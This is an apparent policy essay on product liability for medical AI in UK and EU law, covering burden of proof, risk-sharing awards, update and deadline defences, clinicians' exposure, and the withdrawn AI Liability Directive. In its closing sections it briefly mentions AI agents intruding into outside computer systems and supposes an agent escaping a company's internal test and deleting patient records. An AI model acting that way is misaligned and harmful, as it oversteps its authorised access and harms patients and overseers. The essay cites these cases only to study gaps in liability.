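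The Commission also asked in its terms of reference whether AI's autonomy and adaptiveness make it hard to show that a product fell short of what people are entitled to expect. A structured test would help with this only if it specified what the court is judging. For a dosing program that keeps learning, this could be the program as the company sold it, the program at the time of the injury, or the limits the company put on its learning.

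### Sharing the loss when the cause is uncertain

Under the 1987 Act, the claimant always has the burden of proof, and Legal 500 confirms that a court cannot reverse that burden. The Law Commission proposes a presumption of defect, which the maker could rebut, and a way to share risk when the evidential difficulties are exceptional.

How much the presumption helps patients depends on what they must prove to obtain it. English civil courts, like Irish ones, already require proof only that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so copying the directive's presumption for likely defects would change little. To make a difference in England, the presumption would have to require less, perhaps only credible evidence that the program behaved abnormally. Makers would then have to explain more of their products' failures, and would sometimes pay for injuries their products did not cause.

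The word "exceptional" could also cause difficulty because it suggests a comparison with other claims. If most cases about medical AI turn out to be hard to prove, a maker could argue that none of them is exceptional. The directive uses "excessive" instead, so a court applying it asks whether the claimant's task is too hard.

Risk-sharing would be a larger change. Courts normally award full compensation or none. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in diagnosing his cancer reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt diagnosis, and the majority refused to compensate him for the lost chance.

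One way to share risk is to reduce compensation to reflect uncertainty about what caused the harm. Suppose 30 patients each lose £90,000 after a retinal program misses their disease. As in the bus driver's case, the program's defect probably caused 11 of the missed diagnoses, but nobody can tell which ones.

- Total loss: 30 × £90,000 = £2,700,000
- Loss caused by the defect: 11 × £90,000 = £990,000
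- Award to each patient if they share the risk: £90,000 × 11/30 = £33,000

Under the usual rule, no patient can show that she is probably one of the 11, so all 30 lose and the company pays nothing. With risk-sharing, the company pays £990,000, the amount of harm its program caused. Nineteen patients receive money for harm the program did not cause, and the other 11 receive too little. That still seems better than leaving all 30 without compensation.

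Risk-sharing would hurt patients with stronger cases. If the defect explained 20 of the 30 missed diagnoses, every patient could prove causation under the usual rule and recover £90,000. With risk-sharing, each would receive £60,000. To protect them, the law could apply risk-sharing only to claims that would otherwise fail. Companies would object that they then paid in full when the probability of causation was above 50% and in part when it was below, and so paid for more harm overall than they had caused.

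### Updates and deadlines

The Law Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. These include the defence that the defect arose after supply, which could still defeat a British claim about the insulin pump whose faulty 2029 update repeated a dose.

The proposed definitions of product and supply alone might solve much of this problem. If software is a product and a download counts as supply, the company supplied a new and defective product when it sent the update. But the definitions would not cover a missing update, because the company supplied nothing, and they would not clearly cover a harmful pattern that the pump learned from its user. The Commission would need to amend the defence for those cases, perhaps by making it depend on whether the maker still controls the product, as the directive does. Companies would then have to keep old devices safe for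 longer, and some might stop supporting them earlier to avoid the expense.

The development risk defence also needs attention because the British version is, on its face, more lenient to companies than the directive's. The British version depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered the defect, while the directive's depends on whether anyone could have discovered it. The EU court declined in 1997 to hold that the British wording broke EU law, and Burton interpreted it in line with the 1985 directive. If Parliament rewrites the defences without settling which test applies, makers of learning software could argue for the more lenient one.

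The longer deadline for latent harm would help patients whose injuries take years to appear. For example, a planning program might give a girl too much radiation during cancer treatment, causing a second cancer 15 years later. Under the present ten-year limit, her claim would have expired before she knew she was ill. With a 25-year limit she could still sue, but she would need to find out which version of the program planned her treatment. Manufacturers and hospitals would have to keep old versions and records for decades.

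### Doctors and the "liability sink"

Doctors also have an interest in these reforms, because a patient who cannot sue a software company may sue her doctor instead. Doctors may face legal risk whether or not they use AI. The Jurisdiction Taskforce thought professionals could be negligent if they used unsuitable AI, did not check its answers, or failed to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

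The UK's medicines and devices regulator set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in 2025 to advise on new rules. In its report of 11 September 2026, the Commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong, and said they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims and complaints, welcomed this and the report's recommendations on liability, but was disappointed that the Commission had not specifically recommended updating product liability law. Medical Protection believes clearer rules would protect doctors from blame for software errors and encourage companies to design safer programs.

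Changing the 1987 Act would help doctors less than patients. Suppose a defective program and a careless radiologist both contribute to a missed cancer, and the patient loses £200,000. If the program counted as a product, the patient could recover the full sum from its maker. The maker could then ask a court to make the radiologist or the hospital contribute. If the court set the radiologist's share at 30%, the radiologist or the hospital would still owe £60,000.

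A contract could shift even more of the loss. The Act prevents a company from excluding its liability to an injured patient, but not from requiring a hospital to reimburse what it pays her. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. None of the Law Commission's main proposals deals with such contracts, so doctors' organisations have good reason to ask for a separate rule, though suppliers would probably charge hospitals more if it were adopted.

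Medical Protection and the parliamentary committee both want whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That is often the developer. But a radiologist looking at the scan may be better placed to notice a large tumour that the program missed, and a rule that always protected her from liability would give her less reason to check the program's work.

### Judging how a product behaves

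The Law Commission's proposals and the 2024 directive both keep the basic idea of a defective product, but the law professor Mindy Duffourc argues that AI does not fit that idea well. In the abstract of *New Defects*, which Legal Theory Blog published in November 2026, she contrasts the "behavior" of AI products with the static conditions of traditional products. A cracked seal is in a pump before anybody is hurt, and an engineer can find it afterwards. A learning program may be harmless for a year and then give a dangerous dose in circumstances that nobody tested.

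Legal standards for behaviour, such as reasonable care, apply to people and organisations, so a court cannot apply them to a device such as a pump. Duffourc therefore proposes a uniform way to decide which digital technologies are products, and a new category of "risk management defects" for products that behave.

The phrase suggests that a court would ask how well a product's risks had been controlled, instead of looking for a fault behind one harmful action. That would simplify the argument for the boy in Cologne whose pump learned to predict a rise in glucose after every gap in its readings. His lawyers would not have to show exactly what the program had learned, or that the pattern itself was a defect. They could point out that the pump had no limit on the doses it could learn to give and no check that reversed a harmful change. He would probably win, as he might under the broader reading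 of the directive.

The bus driver's claim would be less certain. If the retinal program rejected poor photographs, worked about equally well for different groups and warned patients to return within a year, its risks might be well managed even though it missed her disease. She would then bear the loss of her sight, as she might under a test based on average accuracy. If the company had no way to discover how much disease its program missed, she would have a stronger case, but she would still need to show that better monitoring would have saved her sight.

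This approach could become a negligence test, because a failure to investigate complaints, unlike a missing dose limit, is a fact about the company's conduct rather than the pump. If a court looked mainly at conduct, a company could escape liability by proving that it had managed the risks carefully, and the patient would lose the main benefit of strict liability. To keep liability strict, the court should ask whether the product's safeguards were good enough, regardless of whether the company reasonably believed they were.

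The extra cost would vary by maker. Medical device companies in the EU already have to run risk management systems, so they have much of the evidence a court would want. A company with a general chatbot may have no comparable records of how it answers medical questions, and might need to start testing and monitoring those answers.

### The abandoned AI liability directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside what became the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who still had to prove fault, for example in a claim against a hospital that had misused a program.

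Courts could have ordered companies and users to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Suppose a hospital ignored instructions to discard blurred photographs, and its retinal program reported a diseased eye as healthy after analyzing one. The patient would still have to prove that the hospital broke its duty and that the wrong result led to her injury. But if it was reasonably likely that the blurred photograph had influenced the result, the court could presume that it had, and the hospital would have to prove otherwise.

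The proposal's recitals excluded harm from a human decision in which AI had only provided advice. A patient whose doctor wrongly accepted a program's suggestion would therefore have had to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Intrusions by AI agents into outside computer systems revived the argument in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October that divided the parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. She argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative,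 and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. She accused the Greens and Socialists of "screaming for more regulation". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also argued that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the centre-right was not entirely united. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, lists the German centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

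Kokalari has a point about making new rules before the old ones apply, but the AI Act does not compensate injured patients. Regulators can use it to fine a company, but the patient does not receive the fine. The 2024 directive answers van Sparrentak better, because it already treats the maker of defective medical software like the maker of the charger.

Her argument is stronger for AI that companies are still testing, because a maker has a defence under the 2024 directive if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. EU law already requires member states to have compensation arrangements for patients in formal trials of medical devices. But if an AI agent escaped during a company's internal test and deleted a patient's records, the patient might have to prove negligence.

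Patients would use a revived directive mainly in claims against clinics that misuse a program that is not defective, since product liability cannot help them there. Hospitals would have to keep better records of how their staff used AI and would find it harder to defend cases where those records were missing.
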